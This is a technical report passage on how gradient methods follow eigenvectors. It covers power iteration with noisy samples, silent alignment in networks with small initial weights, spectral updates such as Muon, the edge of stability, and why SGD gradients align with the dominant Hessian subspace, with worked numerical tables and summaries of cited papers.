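The hardest conditions to tell apart are a run that needs more samples and a run whose step is too large. Both have a Rayleigh quotient at the average eigenvalue and a mutual overlap of about 1/√d. To distinguish them, one can run several step sizes on the same stream, each half the previous one, and see which run's Rayleigh quotient rises first. Each run needs only its own vector. If the largest step is above the limit of 2θ² and the smallest is below θ², the fastest run needs at most an eighth more samples than a run with the ideal fixed step.

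If none of them rises, any gap is probably small. The best fixed step escapes after about d·log(d)/θ⁴ samples, so a million samples without a rise in 10,000 dimensions suggest that any gap is below about 0.3.

Lowering the step size also shows whether a plateau comes from a fixed step or from two nearly equal eigenvalues. If the step size is the cause, all pairs of runs agree equally well, and halving the step raises both the Rayleigh quotient and the agreement. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, each run settles on its own mixture of v₁ and v₂. The Rayleigh quotients are high and almost identical, but some pairs of runs agree closely while others are nearly perpendicular, and a smaller step does not change that.

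The table gives typical readings in 10,000 dimensions. The first three rows use the spiked model with θ = 1. Row 1 is after 10,000 samples at δ = 1, row 2 uses δ = 3, and row 3 is after a long run at δ = 1. The last row uses a matrix whose top two eigenvalues are 2 and 1.99 and whose others are all 1, with δ = 0.1. The residual column assumes A is available for the check.

| Condition | Rayleigh quotient | Residual | Overlap between runs | Response to a test | Change to make |
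|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough samples yet | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | With more samples, all three readings rise | Continue the run |
| Step too large | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | More samples change nothing; a smaller step starts the escape | Lower the step size below 2θ² |
| Plateau from a fixed step | 1.33 | 0.47 | 0.33 for every pair | Halving the step raises R to 1.60 and the overlap to 0.60 | Lower the step as 1/(gt), or average the iterates |
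| Two nearly equal eigenvalues | 1.90 | 0.29 | Between 0 and 0.90, depending on the pair | Halving the step raises R, but the overlaps stay scattered | Track two vectors, or accept any direction with a high R |

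## Predicting early training in neural networks with small initial weights

A neural network that starts with very small weights can train for hundreds of steps while its loss, the measure of its error, hardly falls. In networks simple enough to analyse, gradient descent performs a power iteration during that time. The hidden units turn towards the top eigenvector of a matrix computed from the training data, growing as they turn. One can therefore predict which direction the network will learn first and roughly when the loss will start to fall.

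### Linearising the loss around zero

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. It multiplies an input x by Vᵀ to get the values of its hidden units, and multiplies those by U to get the output UVᵀx. Suppose the inputs are whitened, which means that their covariance is the identity. The squared error is then, up to a constant,

½‖UVᵀ − C‖²,

where C is the average of yxᵀ over the training examples with targets y, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Training this network amounts to factorising C.

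Since C need not be symmetric or even square, it has singular values in place of eigenvalues. There are perpendicular unit vectors r₁, r₂, … and l₁, l₂, … with Crᵢ = σᵢlᵢ, and the singular values σᵢ run from the largest down. To get back to eigenvectors, stack the outgoing and incoming weights of one hidden unit into a single vector w, and let A be the symmetric matrix with block rows (0, C) and (Cᵀ, 0). Multiplying out the loss gives

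½‖C‖² − (the sum of ½wᵀAw over the hidden units) + ½‖UVᵀ‖².

The last term is fourth order in the weights, so it is negligible when the weights are near zero. Gradient descent on the loss is then gradient ascent on the quadratic objective, separately for each hidden unit and without rescaling.

The eigenvalues of A are the σᵢ, their negatives and possibly some zeros. The eigenvector for σᵢ is (lᵢ, rᵢ)/√2, so λ₁ is σ₁ and the gap is σ₁ − σ₂. A unit's component along the i-th eigenvector grows as e^(σᵢt), where t is again the step size times the number of steps. The unit's overlap with v₁ obeys the growth law λ₁ − R, even though nothing rescales w.

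The table shows solutions of the exact equations for a network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden unit, where C has singular values 2 and 1. All four weights start at 10⁻³ in one run and at 10⁻⁶ in the other.

| Time | Overlap with v₁, either start | Loss, weights start at 10⁻³ | Loss, weights start at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 2 | 0.991 | 2.494 | 2.500 |
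| 3 | 0.999 | 2.210 | 2.500 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.568 | 2.500 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 2.499 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The size of the starting weights affects when the loss falls but not the overlap. Making the weights a thousand times smaller at the start delays the fall by about 3.5 units of time. The remaining loss of 0.5 comes from the second singular value, which a network with a single hidden unit cannot also fit.

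Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, proved an early version of this result for the harder problem of recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. They ran gradient descent on U to fit the unknown matrix as UUᵀ, and showed that, from a small start U₀, the first iterates are close to (I + ηM)ᵏU₀ after k steps. M is a rough estimate of the unknown matrix, computed directly from the measurements. This is the gradient step for a known matrix, repeated k times without the rescaling. They divided the run into three phases. The columns of U first align with the leading eigenvectors of M, then the weakest relevant direction grows to full size, and finally the error shrinks to a floor that depends on the size of U₀.

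In the experiments, the unknown matrix was 200 × 200 with rank 5, and there were 10,000 measurements. A factor with 180 columns has 36,000 entries, so many wrong matrices fit the measurements perfectly. When the initialization scale was 0.001, the errors on the measurements and on the true matrix both fell. When it was 0.5, the error on the measurements fell to machine precision, but the error on the true matrix barely changed. The power-iteration phase needs a small initialization, and in this problem the run found the right matrix only when that phase occurred.

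### Singular vectors by gradient descent

The same loss can serve as a way to compute eigenvectors and singular vectors. Gan, Jedra and Shah (2025), in *k-SVD with Gradient Descent*, fit xxᵀ to a symmetric matrix A with no negative eigenvalues, using a step size that depends on the current length of x. Their update is

x ← ½(x + Ax/‖x‖²).

Apart from the factor ½, this is the ordinary gradient step with η = 1/‖x‖². They prove that ‖x‖² approaches λ₁, so the step size approaches 1/λ₁ even if λ₁ is unknown. Each step then multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by (λ₁ + λ₂)/(2λ₁), or 1 − g/(2λ₁). Their theorem bounds the number of steps by a multiple of (σ₁ + σ₂)/(σ₁ − σ₂), times a logarithm of the accuracy, where the singular values σ₁ and σ₂ of such a matrix are its eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. If the top two eigenvalues are equal, x aligns with the plane spanned by their eigenvectors.

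When A has only one non-zero eigenvalue and x already points along v₁, each update replaces the length ℓ of x with ½(ℓ + λ₁/ℓ). This is Heron's method, a much older way of finding √λ₁. For λ₁ = 2 and a starting length of 1, the first three updates give lengths of 1.5, 1.417 and 1.4142.

The method finds the singular vectors of a rectangular matrix C when applied to CᵀC, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values σᵢ². The gap is then σ₁² − σ₂². Further singular vectors can be found one at a time.

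This method moves away from zero quickly. If x starts with length 0.001 and λ₁ = 2, the first step makes it about 1,000 long, and the length then halves at each step until it is close to √2. A network stays near zero for a long time because its step size is fixed and its gradient is proportional to its tiny weights.

### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) coined the term "silent alignment" in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* for weights learning their directions before the loss falls. They studied a single-output linear network trained on a target equal to s times a unit-variance linear function of the inputs. The weights align within a time of about 1/s, whatever their initial size, while the loss begins to fall only after about (1/s)·log(s/σ²), where σ² sets the variance of the initial weights.

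*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) gives a more detailed account. It treats networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs are all large and in fixed proportion, and C has many singular values to learn. Training starts with U = 0 and with columns of V that are perpendicular, random in direction and of squared length 2ε. The paper's symbol for this scale is ρ, which this report uses for the overlap.

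This start makes the problem exactly solvable. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes VᵀV − UᵀU, because both terms change at the same rate, so the difference stays at 2εI. Substituting this into the equations for U and V, and stacking U on top of V to form a matrix W, gives

dW/dt = A_ε W − ½W(WᵀW),

where A_ε is A with −ε and +ε added on the diagonals of its two halves. This is a matrix form of Oja's equation. The subtracted term only recombines the columns of W, so it limits their growth without changing the space they span. At every moment that space is the one that the columns of e^(tA_ε)W(0) span, which means that power iteration on several vectors governs the directions even after the weights have become large.

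With small ε the run separates into two phases:

- At times that do not grow as ε shrinks, UVᵀ has a size of order ε and the loss stays at its starting value, but the space of directions that UVᵀ uses turns towards that of C.
- At times of order log(1/ε), the singular values of UVᵀ rise from near zero to those of C, starting with the largest. After a time s·log(1/ε), the network has learned the singular values above 1/(2s) and almost nothing of the others.

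The threshold 1/(2s) follows from the growth rates. The squared weights along the i-th direction start at about ε and grow as e^(2σᵢt), so they reach full size at about t = log(1/ε)/(2σᵢ). With ε = 10⁻⁸, a step size of 0.01 and singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5, the loss should start at 2.625 and drop to 0.625 near step 460, to 0.125 near step 920, and to zero near step 1,840. Between drops, the network stays near a saddle point, where it has learned some of the singular values exactly and the weights along the next direction are still growing from a tiny size.

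The main simulations used 500 inputs, 500 outputs, 375 hidden units and a matrix C with 275 non-zero singular values, with a step size of 0.001 and averages over 10 runs. Martin and colleagues measured how far the space of input directions the network uses was from its final position. This error followed nearly the same curve in t for every small ε, and the curve matched the theory without any fitted parameter. The loss stayed flat for longer as ε shrank, but the loss curves moved closer together when plotted against t/log(1/ε). At ε = 10⁻⁸, the distribution of the network's singular values filled in from the largest values down.

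With a few dozen dimensions, the loss fell in visible steps. With hundreds, neighbouring steps merged into a smooth decline, so a network with a smooth loss curve may still be learning its directions in order of strength.

In another set of runs, the network had 275 hidden units and C had 450 non-zero singular values. The network learned only the 275 largest, because a network cannot learn more directions than it has hidden units.

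During the silent phase, the space of the top k directions converges at a rate set by the gap between σ_k and σ_{k+1}, with a squared error that falls as e^(−2(σ_k − σ_{k+1})t). If 275 singular values are spread evenly between 0.35 and 2, neighbours are 0.006 apart, so separating two of them takes a time of about 170. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the network starts to learn the largest at about time 5 and the smallest at about time 26. By then it has found the space of relevant directions but not the individual directions within it. When there is no gap at the cut-off, Martin and colleagues prove only that the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/t.

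The alignment time does not grow with the dimension here because the number of hidden units grows too. A random 375-dimensional subspace of a 500-dimensional space already contains a large part of every direction. A single hidden unit with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has a typical starting overlap of only 0.007 with v₁. If C has one non-zero singular value, the unit takes a time of about 5/σ₁ to put half its squared length along v₁. With a starting squared length of 10⁻⁸, the loss falls at about 14/σ₁, so alignment still comes first but takes up about a third of the wait. With as many hidden units as inputs, the starting matrix VVᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so UVᵀ points along C from the first step and no alignment is needed.

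### When the data are not whitened

The linear approximation near zero does not need whitened inputs, because the input covariance appears only in the fourth-order term. But without whitening, C depends on both the target function and the input covariance. If the target is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 100, then C is (1, 100). A network with small initial weights therefore first turns almost entirely towards x₂, although the target weights both inputs equally. The overlap between C and the target's weights, (1, 1), is 0.71.

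Atanasov and colleagues show that when the inputs are not whitened, the network's weights must change direction again while the loss falls, so the alignment is no longer silent, that is, finished before the loss falls. They also trained a nonlinear network on 1,000 small photographs whitened to different degrees, and the alignment settled earlier when the images were closer to fully whitened.

### A strong direction that carries no information

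The problem is worse when the strongest input direction, v₁, is unrelated to the target. Phase retrieval means recovering a hidden unit vector w⋆ from squared measurements y = (xᵀw⋆)², which lose the sign of xᵀw⋆. In *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026) fit such data with a network whose hidden units square their inputs, so its output is the sum of (xᵀw)² over the units. The inputs come from the spiked covariance model, but v₁ is perpendicular to w⋆, so y doesn't depend on the input's component along v₁.

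Near zero, each hidden unit again climbs a quadratic objective. Its matrix is the average of y·xxᵀ, which works out as

I + 2w⋆w⋆ᵀ + θ²v₁v₁ᵀ.

The eigenvalue along w⋆ is 3, because the average fourth power of a standard normal number is 3. Along v₁ it is 1 + θ², and in every other direction it is 1. If θ² is above 2, the top eigenvector is the irrelevant direction v₁, and gradient descent from small initial weights moves towards it.

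Let a, b and c be the whole network's squared weights along w⋆, along v₁ and along each remaining direction. At first they grow as e^(24t), e^(8(1 + θ²)t) and e^(8t) in the paper's units. In the paper's example run, d = 300 and θ² = 10, so the rate along v₁ is 88.

1. In the growth phase, b outruns the others. It rises from about 0.00003 to 0.03 and stops there, because the network's output along v₁ has become too large for the targets. Meanwhile a is still below 0.001. The alignment, which is a divided by the root of the sum of all squared coefficients, starts at 0.058 and, according to the paper's equations, falls to about 0.01.
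2. In the alignment phase, a keeps growing exponentially, since the error along w⋆ is still almost as large as at the start. The weights along v₁ shrink again as the network comes to fit the data, and the alignment approaches 1.

With exact gradients and small steps, the misdirection is therefore temporary, but it takes time to correct. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(16(1 + θ²)), so a stronger irrelevant direction means smaller steps, and the useful direction grows more slowly per step.

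The remedy is a spectral update, which takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient matrix, replaces every non-zero singular value by 1, and takes a step along the result. Muon, an optimiser that has matched or beaten Adam in training large language models, combines a fast approximation of this step with momentum. In the phase retrieval problem, the spectral update adds the same amount η to √a, √b and √c at every step, so all directions grow equally in the growth phase and the alignment does not fall. The weights along v₁ and the remaining directions stop growing when they reach the size at which the gradient changes sign, and they stay near that size while √a keeps rising.

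The speedup depends on θ². At the largest step sizes that the theorems allow, and ignoring constants, gradient descent needs about θ²·log(d) steps and the spectral update needs about √(d + θ²). For d = 10,000, the spectral update is faster only when θ² is above roughly 11. The spectral update also gives up an advantage of gradient descent, which grows the top eigenvector faster than any other direction. That eigenvector is the useful direction when θ² is below 2.

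The experiments compare the two methods in harder conditions:

- With 300 inputs, 100 hidden units, random starts and batches of 5,000 samples, Braun and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 steps over a grid of step sizes and spike strengths. When the spike was strong, gradient descent failed to align at moderately large step sizes, while the spectral update still aligned.
- They then let the input variances fall as 1/i² from one direction to the next and placed the signal among the weakest directions. After 1,000 steps with batches of 500, gradient descent was still nearly perpendicular to the signal. The spectral update's alignment first dropped and then rose well above that of gradient descent. The loss was erratic for both, so it would not have revealed the difference.
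- In a test on images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, they added a random multiple of one fixed pattern, unrelated to the digit, to each image. A two-layer nonlinear network struggled to separate the digits with gradient descent and was much more stable with the spectral update or Muon.

### From simple models to large networks

Atanasov and colleagues provide the best support for extending the linear picture to nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged, on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. They tracked the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel aligned with the labels by about time 50, while the loss began to change at about time 300. The kernel also aligned first in a deeper image-recognition network, which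 they trained with Adam on 100 whitened photographs. These tests are small and use favourable data, but they show that the effect is not limited to linear networks.

Early training also looks linear in less controlled settings. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* reports earlier experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier accounted for much of a highly nonlinear network's early predictions, before the network learned more complex functions. This would be expected if the average of yxᵀ drives early growth.

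*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also cites work by Shah and colleagues in which this early preference for simple features hurt the final result on harder or noisier tasks.

The linear analysis cannot predict early training on some tasks. In a parity task, the label depends on whether the number of ones among a few chosen input bits is odd or even. If there are at least two such bits, no single bit correlates with the label, so C is zero and none of the growth rates above applies. This obstacle resembles a high information exponent. Networks still learn such tasks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments from 2022 in which the loss dropped suddenly after a long plateau, although a measurable signal of the right bits had been growing steadily before the drop. Hidden progress during a plateau therefore also occurs in cases that power iteration, its explanation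 in linear networks, does not cover.

In a three-layer network, the gradient for each layer is a product of the weights in the other two, so weights of size a grow at a rate proportional to a² instead of a, as with two layers. Growth from a start of 0.001 then takes on the order of 1,000/σ₁, compared with about 7/σ₁ for two layers. Atanasov and colleagues found that in linear networks with three or more layers, smaller starting weights delay alignment and the fall in loss in the same way, so they no longer separate the two. Alignment still came first in their simulations. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proofs of step-by-step learning from a small start cover linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, and the full course of training in deeper networks remains an open problem.

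The analyses also use exact gradients. With small batches, each step near zero multiplies the weights by a new, noisy estimate of A, as in Oja's algorithm, so the step-size limits for noisy samples should apply here too. The choice of optimiser also matters. Under the spectral update, the singular values of the gradient no longer set the growth rates, so one cannot predict the order of learning from the singular values of C for a network trained with Muon.

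For large networks, the theory is more useful as a warning about relying on the loss curve than for predicting the timing of early training. Martin and colleagues point out that someone who sets the step size by watching the loss may disturb the alignment while the loss is still flat. Measuring the directions of the weights avoids this. In a linear network, one can compute the top singular vectors of C from the data before training and compare the weights with them. Nobody has a comparably simple target for a deep nonlinear network. Even in the linear case, the prediction covers only the early phase, because the curvature of the loss limits the step size later.

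## Minimising a quadratic loss: which eigenvector the iterate and the gradient follow

Later in training, a network's weights settle towards a minimum of the loss. Around a minimum the loss is close to a bowl, ½wᵀAw, where w now stands for the displacement from the minimum and all the eigenvalues of A are positive. Gradient descent moves downhill:

w ← w − ηAw = (I − ηA)w.

Each descent step multiplies the component along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, so the component with the largest |1 − ηλᵢ| comes to dominate. Which component that is depends on the step size. In ascent, the factor is 1 + ηλᵢ, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate at any step size.

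### From the bottom eigenvector to the top one

Since 1 − ηλ decreases as λ increases, its absolute value is largest at λ₁ or λ_d. The absolute values at these two eigenvalues are equal when ηλ₁ − 1 = 1 − ηλ_d, which gives η = 2/(λ₁ + λ_d). For smaller η, w turns towards the bottom eigenvector v_d. For η between this value and 2/λ₁, w turns towards the top eigenvector v₁ while still shrinking. Above 2/λ₁, the component along v₁ grows without limit. Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, describe the same ranges and note that the component along v₁ changes sign at every step once η exceeds 1/λ₁.

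The table follows a run with eigenvalues 10 and 1 that starts at w = (1, 1), in eigenvector coordinates.

| Step size η | Factor on v₁ | Factor on v₂ | Size of the two components after 20 steps | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 and 0.122 | 0.0074 |
| 0.182 | −0.818 | 0.818 | 0.018 and 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.122 and 0.015 | 0.074 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.79 | 6.7 and 0.009 | 226 |

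At η = 0.1 the first step removes the top component, leaving only v₂. At η = 0.19 the top component shrinks by 10 per cent a step and the bottom one by 19 per cent, so the overlap with v₁ reaches 0.993. The two runs end at almost the same distance from the minimum, but the loss is ten times higher in the second because the curvature is ten times larger along v₁. The loss is lowest at η = 2/11, or about 0.182, where both components shrink equally fast. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* derives 2/(λ₁ + λ_d) as the step with the best worst-case factor.

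v₁ dominates only in a narrow range of step sizes, which makes up a fraction λ_d/(λ₁ + λ_d) of the stable ones. That fraction is 9 per cent here and 0.1 per cent for eigenvalues 1,000 and 1. Someone who picks a fixed step for a fixed quadratic will rarely land in this range by accident.

The gradient Aw has a larger overlap with v₁ than w does, because A multiplies each eigenvector component of w by its eigenvalue. At the start of the example, the overlap is 0.707 for w and 0.995 for the gradient.

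### What is left when a run stops early

The direction of the remaining displacement matters if the run stops before it reaches the minimum. At a loss of 0.005 in the example, the iterate is 0.032 from the minimum if the displacement is along v₁ and 0.1 if it is along v₂. If performance on new data depends more on the distance from the minimum than on the training loss, the run that ends along v₁ is better, even if it took longer.

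Beugnot and colleagues prove a theorem about this for quadratic training and test losses. They compare two runs stopped at the same training loss, one with a step size below 2/(λ₁ + λ_d) and one with a step size above it. The excess test error of the large-step run is at most 34·κ_test/κ_train times that of the small-step run, where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The bound therefore guarantees a lower excess test error for the large step only if κ_train is more than 34 times κ_test.

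Small batches can have a similar effect at a step size where full-data descent would follow the bottom eigenvector. *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) shows this for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small random batch of the data. In its two-dimensional example, A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and one data point determines the loss along v₁ and another the loss along v₂. With η = 0.275, full-data descent multiplies the components by −0.1 and 0.725 per pass, so it approaches the minimum along v₂.

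Each pass of SGD, taking one point at a time, multiplies the components along v₁ and v₂ by −1.2 and 0.45. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), ten passes bring them to about 3.7 and 0.0002. When the step size then drops to 0.025, both components shrink, and the iterate approaches the minimum along v₁. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression with many more parameters than data points.

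### Steps of fixed length

Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so that every step has length η:

w ← w − η·Aw/‖Aw‖.

Normalised gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent with an effective step size of η/‖Aw‖, which grows as w nears the minimum. Eventually the effective step size exceeds 2/λ₁, and the component of w along v₁ starts to grow. This increases the gradient norm, which reduces the effective step size, so w neither converges nor diverges.

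Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022) proved in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* that w then aligns with the top eigenvector v₁, provided λ₁ > λ₂ and the component of w along v₁ never becomes exactly zero. In the end w alternates across the minimum between Cηv₁ and −(1 − C)ηv₁, up to an overall sign, where C is between 0 and 1 and depends on the starting point.

The proof tracks the rescaled gradient u = Aw/η through two phases. In the preparation phase, for every j, the component of u in the span of v_j, …, v_d shrinks until its length is at most λ_j. Once ‖u‖ is below λ₁, this takes at most (λ₁/λ_j)·ln(λ₁/λ_j) more steps.

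In the alignment phase, the key quantity is the component of u along v₁ at the steps where ‖u‖ is at most λ₁/2. At those steps the effective step size is at least 2/λ₁, so this component does not shrink. ‖u‖ can exceed λ₁/2 for only one step at a time, and Arora and colleagues show that the component is no smaller when ‖u‖ comes back down. Because the component never falls between these steps and is bounded above, it converges. Its relative increase is of the order of the squared angle between u and v₁, so that angle must go to zero.

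With eigenvalues 10 and 1, η = 0.1 and a start at (0.1, 0.1), the first step moves w to (0.0005, 0.090), almost exactly along the bottom eigenvector. Two steps later, w is at (0.093, 0.009). By the ninth step, its component along the top eigenvector v₁ alternates between about 0.092 and −0.008, and the loss alternates between 0.043 and 0.0003.

The gap sets the pace here too. Close to the final oscillation, two steps multiply the component along vᵢ by

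1 − r(1 − r)/(C(1 − C)), with r = λᵢ/λ₁.

For C = ½ and λ₂ close to λ₁, this is about 1 − 4g/λ₁ for v₂. Alignment is then about twice as fast per step as in power iteration, but the number of steps still grows as λ₁/g.

### The edge of stability

For a neural network, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the current weights, takes the place of A. Unlike a fixed A, the Hessian changes during training. Its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. In experiments from 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained networks using full-data gradient descent with a constant step size η. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell in the long run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

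The ranges for a fixed quadratic partly explain this. When the sharpness is about 2/η, each step multiplies the component along v₁ by about −1 and the components along the other positively curved directions by factors smaller in size, so the oscillation along v₁ persists while the others die out. Training brings the network into this narrow range, which a fixed step size would rarely hit. But on a fixed quadratic, any further rise in the sharpness would make the oscillation grow without limit. As *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes, it is remarkable that real training does not diverge.

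Arora and colleagues use the loss (1 + a²)b² to illustrate how jumping across a valley can move a run towards lower sharpness. The valley's floor is the line b = 0, and the curvature across it is 2(1 + a²), so the valley is widest at a = 0. The gradient in the direction of a is 2ab², which has the same sign on both sides of the floor. When the run jumps from side to side, the steps in b therefore cancel while the steps in a add up, moving the run towards a = 0, where the sharpness is lower.

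For normalised descent on general losses with such a valley of minima, they prove that the run reaches the floor within about 1/η steps. Over about the next 1/η² steps, it oscillates along the top eigenvector and drifts along the floor towards lower sharpness. The proof needs a gap between λ₁ and λ₂ everywhere on the floor, and occasional tiny noise (of size η¹⁰⁰). The proof also covers ordinary descent on the square root of the loss, but not the constant-step descent on the loss itself that Cohen and colleagues used.

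Recent work on gradient descent with a constant step size η models the slow drift separately from the oscillation. The central flow follows the downhill direction but stays in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* derives this flow as a formal limit of gradient descent on a loss that combines a steep valley with a weak slope, as the slope weakens. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation. The oscillation then lags behind the sharpness, which reproduces the overshoot above 2/η when training first reaches the edge of stability. When several eigenvalues are at the edge, the sharpness in real training settles somewhat above 2/η.

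*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) tested several such models on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The tested models stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillating weights than a baseline without the self-correction.

### Noise aligns the gradient but not the iterate

In a classification network with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k eigenvalues far larger than the rest. Researchers call the span of their eigenvectors the dominant subspace and everything perpendicular to it the bulk. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon moves into the dominant subspace and stays there, and suggested that learning may happen mostly in that subspace.

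Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyse this on a quadratic with noisy gradients,

w ← w − η(Aw + ξ),

where ξ is random with mean zero. They track the dominant share, the fraction of the squared length of Aw that lies in the dominant subspace, and find a critical step size. Below it the dominant share falls on average. Above it the share rises, unless it is already very high.

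Their formula for the critical step simplifies if all the dominant eigenvalues equal Λ, all the bulk eigenvalues equal λ, and the noise has variance κ² in every direction. Let q and q′ be the mean squared components of w in the dominant subspace and the bulk. The critical step is then

2(Λ − λ)/(Λ² − λ² + κ²/q − κ²/q′).

Without noise, the critical step is 2/(Λ + λ), where the dominant eigenvector changes from the bottom one to the top one. With noise, it depends on the current state of the run. The dominant components shrink fast, so κ²/q soon becomes large and the critical step falls until it reaches the constant step in use, even if that step was far below it at the start.

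The table gives averages for Λ = 100, λ = 1, κ² = 1 and a starting point whose squared components all equal 1. The dimensions and step size (500 directions, 50 of them dominant, and η = 0.003) come from Deng and colleagues' simulations.

| Step | Critical step size | Dominant share of the gradient | Dominant share of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01980 | 99.9% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.00306 | 2.2% | 0.0002% |
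| 670 | 0.00297 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.00300 | 93% | 0.13% |

In the first 20 steps, descent removes almost all of the displacement along the dominant directions, and what remains there is jitter that the noise keeps producing. The bulk component takes many hundreds of steps to shrink, and as it does, the jitter makes up a growing share of the gradient. The vector w stays almost entirely in the bulk throughout.

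Each component of w settles at a variance of ηκ²/(λᵢ(2 − ηλᵢ)), where shrinkage balances noise. For small steps this is proportional to 1/λᵢ. Each component of the gradient is λᵢ times that of w, so its mean square is proportional to λᵢ. The iterate therefore ends up mostly along the flattest directions, while the gradient has its largest components along the steepest.

The gap below the dominant eigenvalues determines how complete the alignment is. Deng and colleagues prove that above a certain level the dominant share falls at any step size, and that this level differs from 1 by an amount of order (λ_{k+1}/λ_k)². They also ran simulations of 30,000 steps each, with ratios λ_k/λ_{k+1} from 5 to 500. In every run the share fell early and rose later, and at larger ratios the final share was closer to 1 and fluctuated less.

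The theory assumes that the dominant subspace is a fixed fraction of all directions, but a network has perhaps ten dominant directions among millions. With equal noise in every direction, even a nearly flat bulk could outweigh them. Real gradient noise is stronger in steep directions, which helps counter this. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) cites evidence that the noise variance grows as λᵢ to a power between 1 and 2. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) notes that noise shaped like the inverse of the Hessian would instead weaken the alignment.

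### Why the gradient can point where no progress is left

Suppose the bulk eigenvalues in the example were 0.01 instead of 1. After 20 steps the dominant share of the gradient would be 99.5 per cent, but about 98 per cent of the loss would come from the bulk, where w has barely moved. Removing most of the remaining loss would therefore require moving along the bulk directions, which contribute little to the gradient.

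A step confined to the dominant subspace cannot use that descent. At the noise level, the pull towards the floor and the new jitter cancel exactly, so the expected loss does not change. Deng and colleagues give a step-size limit for each subspace, and a step confined to that subspace lowers the expected loss if its size is below the limit. In the table's run at step 670, the limit is 0.003 for the dominant subspace, which is exactly the step size in use, and 0.038 for the bulk. At any step size between these limits, a dominant-only update raises the expected loss and a bulk-only update lowers it. The order of the limits can reverse near the end of training, when the bulk has also reached its noise level.

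Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran this test on real networks. They trained with SGD until the gradient lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace, then kept either the part of each update inside that subspace or the rest, called the bulk part. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the dominant part, but training went on about as well as before when they kept only the bulk part, even though this discards most of the gradient. The alignment disappeared when they switched from SGD to full-data gradient descent with a small step, and came back when they returned to SGD. At the edge of stability, the gradient also aligned without batch noise, because the iterate oscillates along the top eigenvectors, and dominant-only updates again failed to reduce the loss.

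Others have repeated the result. Dimlioglu and colleagues found it in local SGD, where four workers each take five steps on their own batches and then average their weights. Their networks were a fully connected one, a convolutional one and a small transformer, each trained on 5,000 examples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, rescaled the two parts of the update separately in a transformer with 2 million parameters:

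- Multiplying the dominant part by anything from 0.1 to 3 hardly changed the speed of training, but larger factors caused more spikes in the loss.
- Multiplying the bulk part by 3 made training much faster.
- Multiplying both by 3 made it diverge.

Zhou and colleagues used this to build an optimiser that estimates the dominant directions by PCA on recent updates, shrinks the update along them and enlarges it along the rest. They prove that PCA on recent gradients finds the top k eigenvectors of a quadratic if, among other conditions, η exceeds 2/(λ_k + λ), where λ is the common eigenvalue of all the other directions. Above this threshold, again, the gradient's components along the steep directions outlast those along the flat ones. Their method trained language models with 72 and 134 million parameters about twice as fast as AdamW, a standard optimiser.

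The dominant part is still useful, however. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) trained small image classifiers with bulk-only updates. Switching to these updates partway through, with a larger step, made the loss fall faster than under SGD at first, but training later became unstable. The sharpness kept rising in these runs, whereas under SGD it levelled off. This fits the valley example, in which the jumps along the top eigenvector push the run towards lower sharpness. They also found that larger bulk steps gave the lowest training loss, while runs that gave more weight to the dominant part had the best test accuracy.

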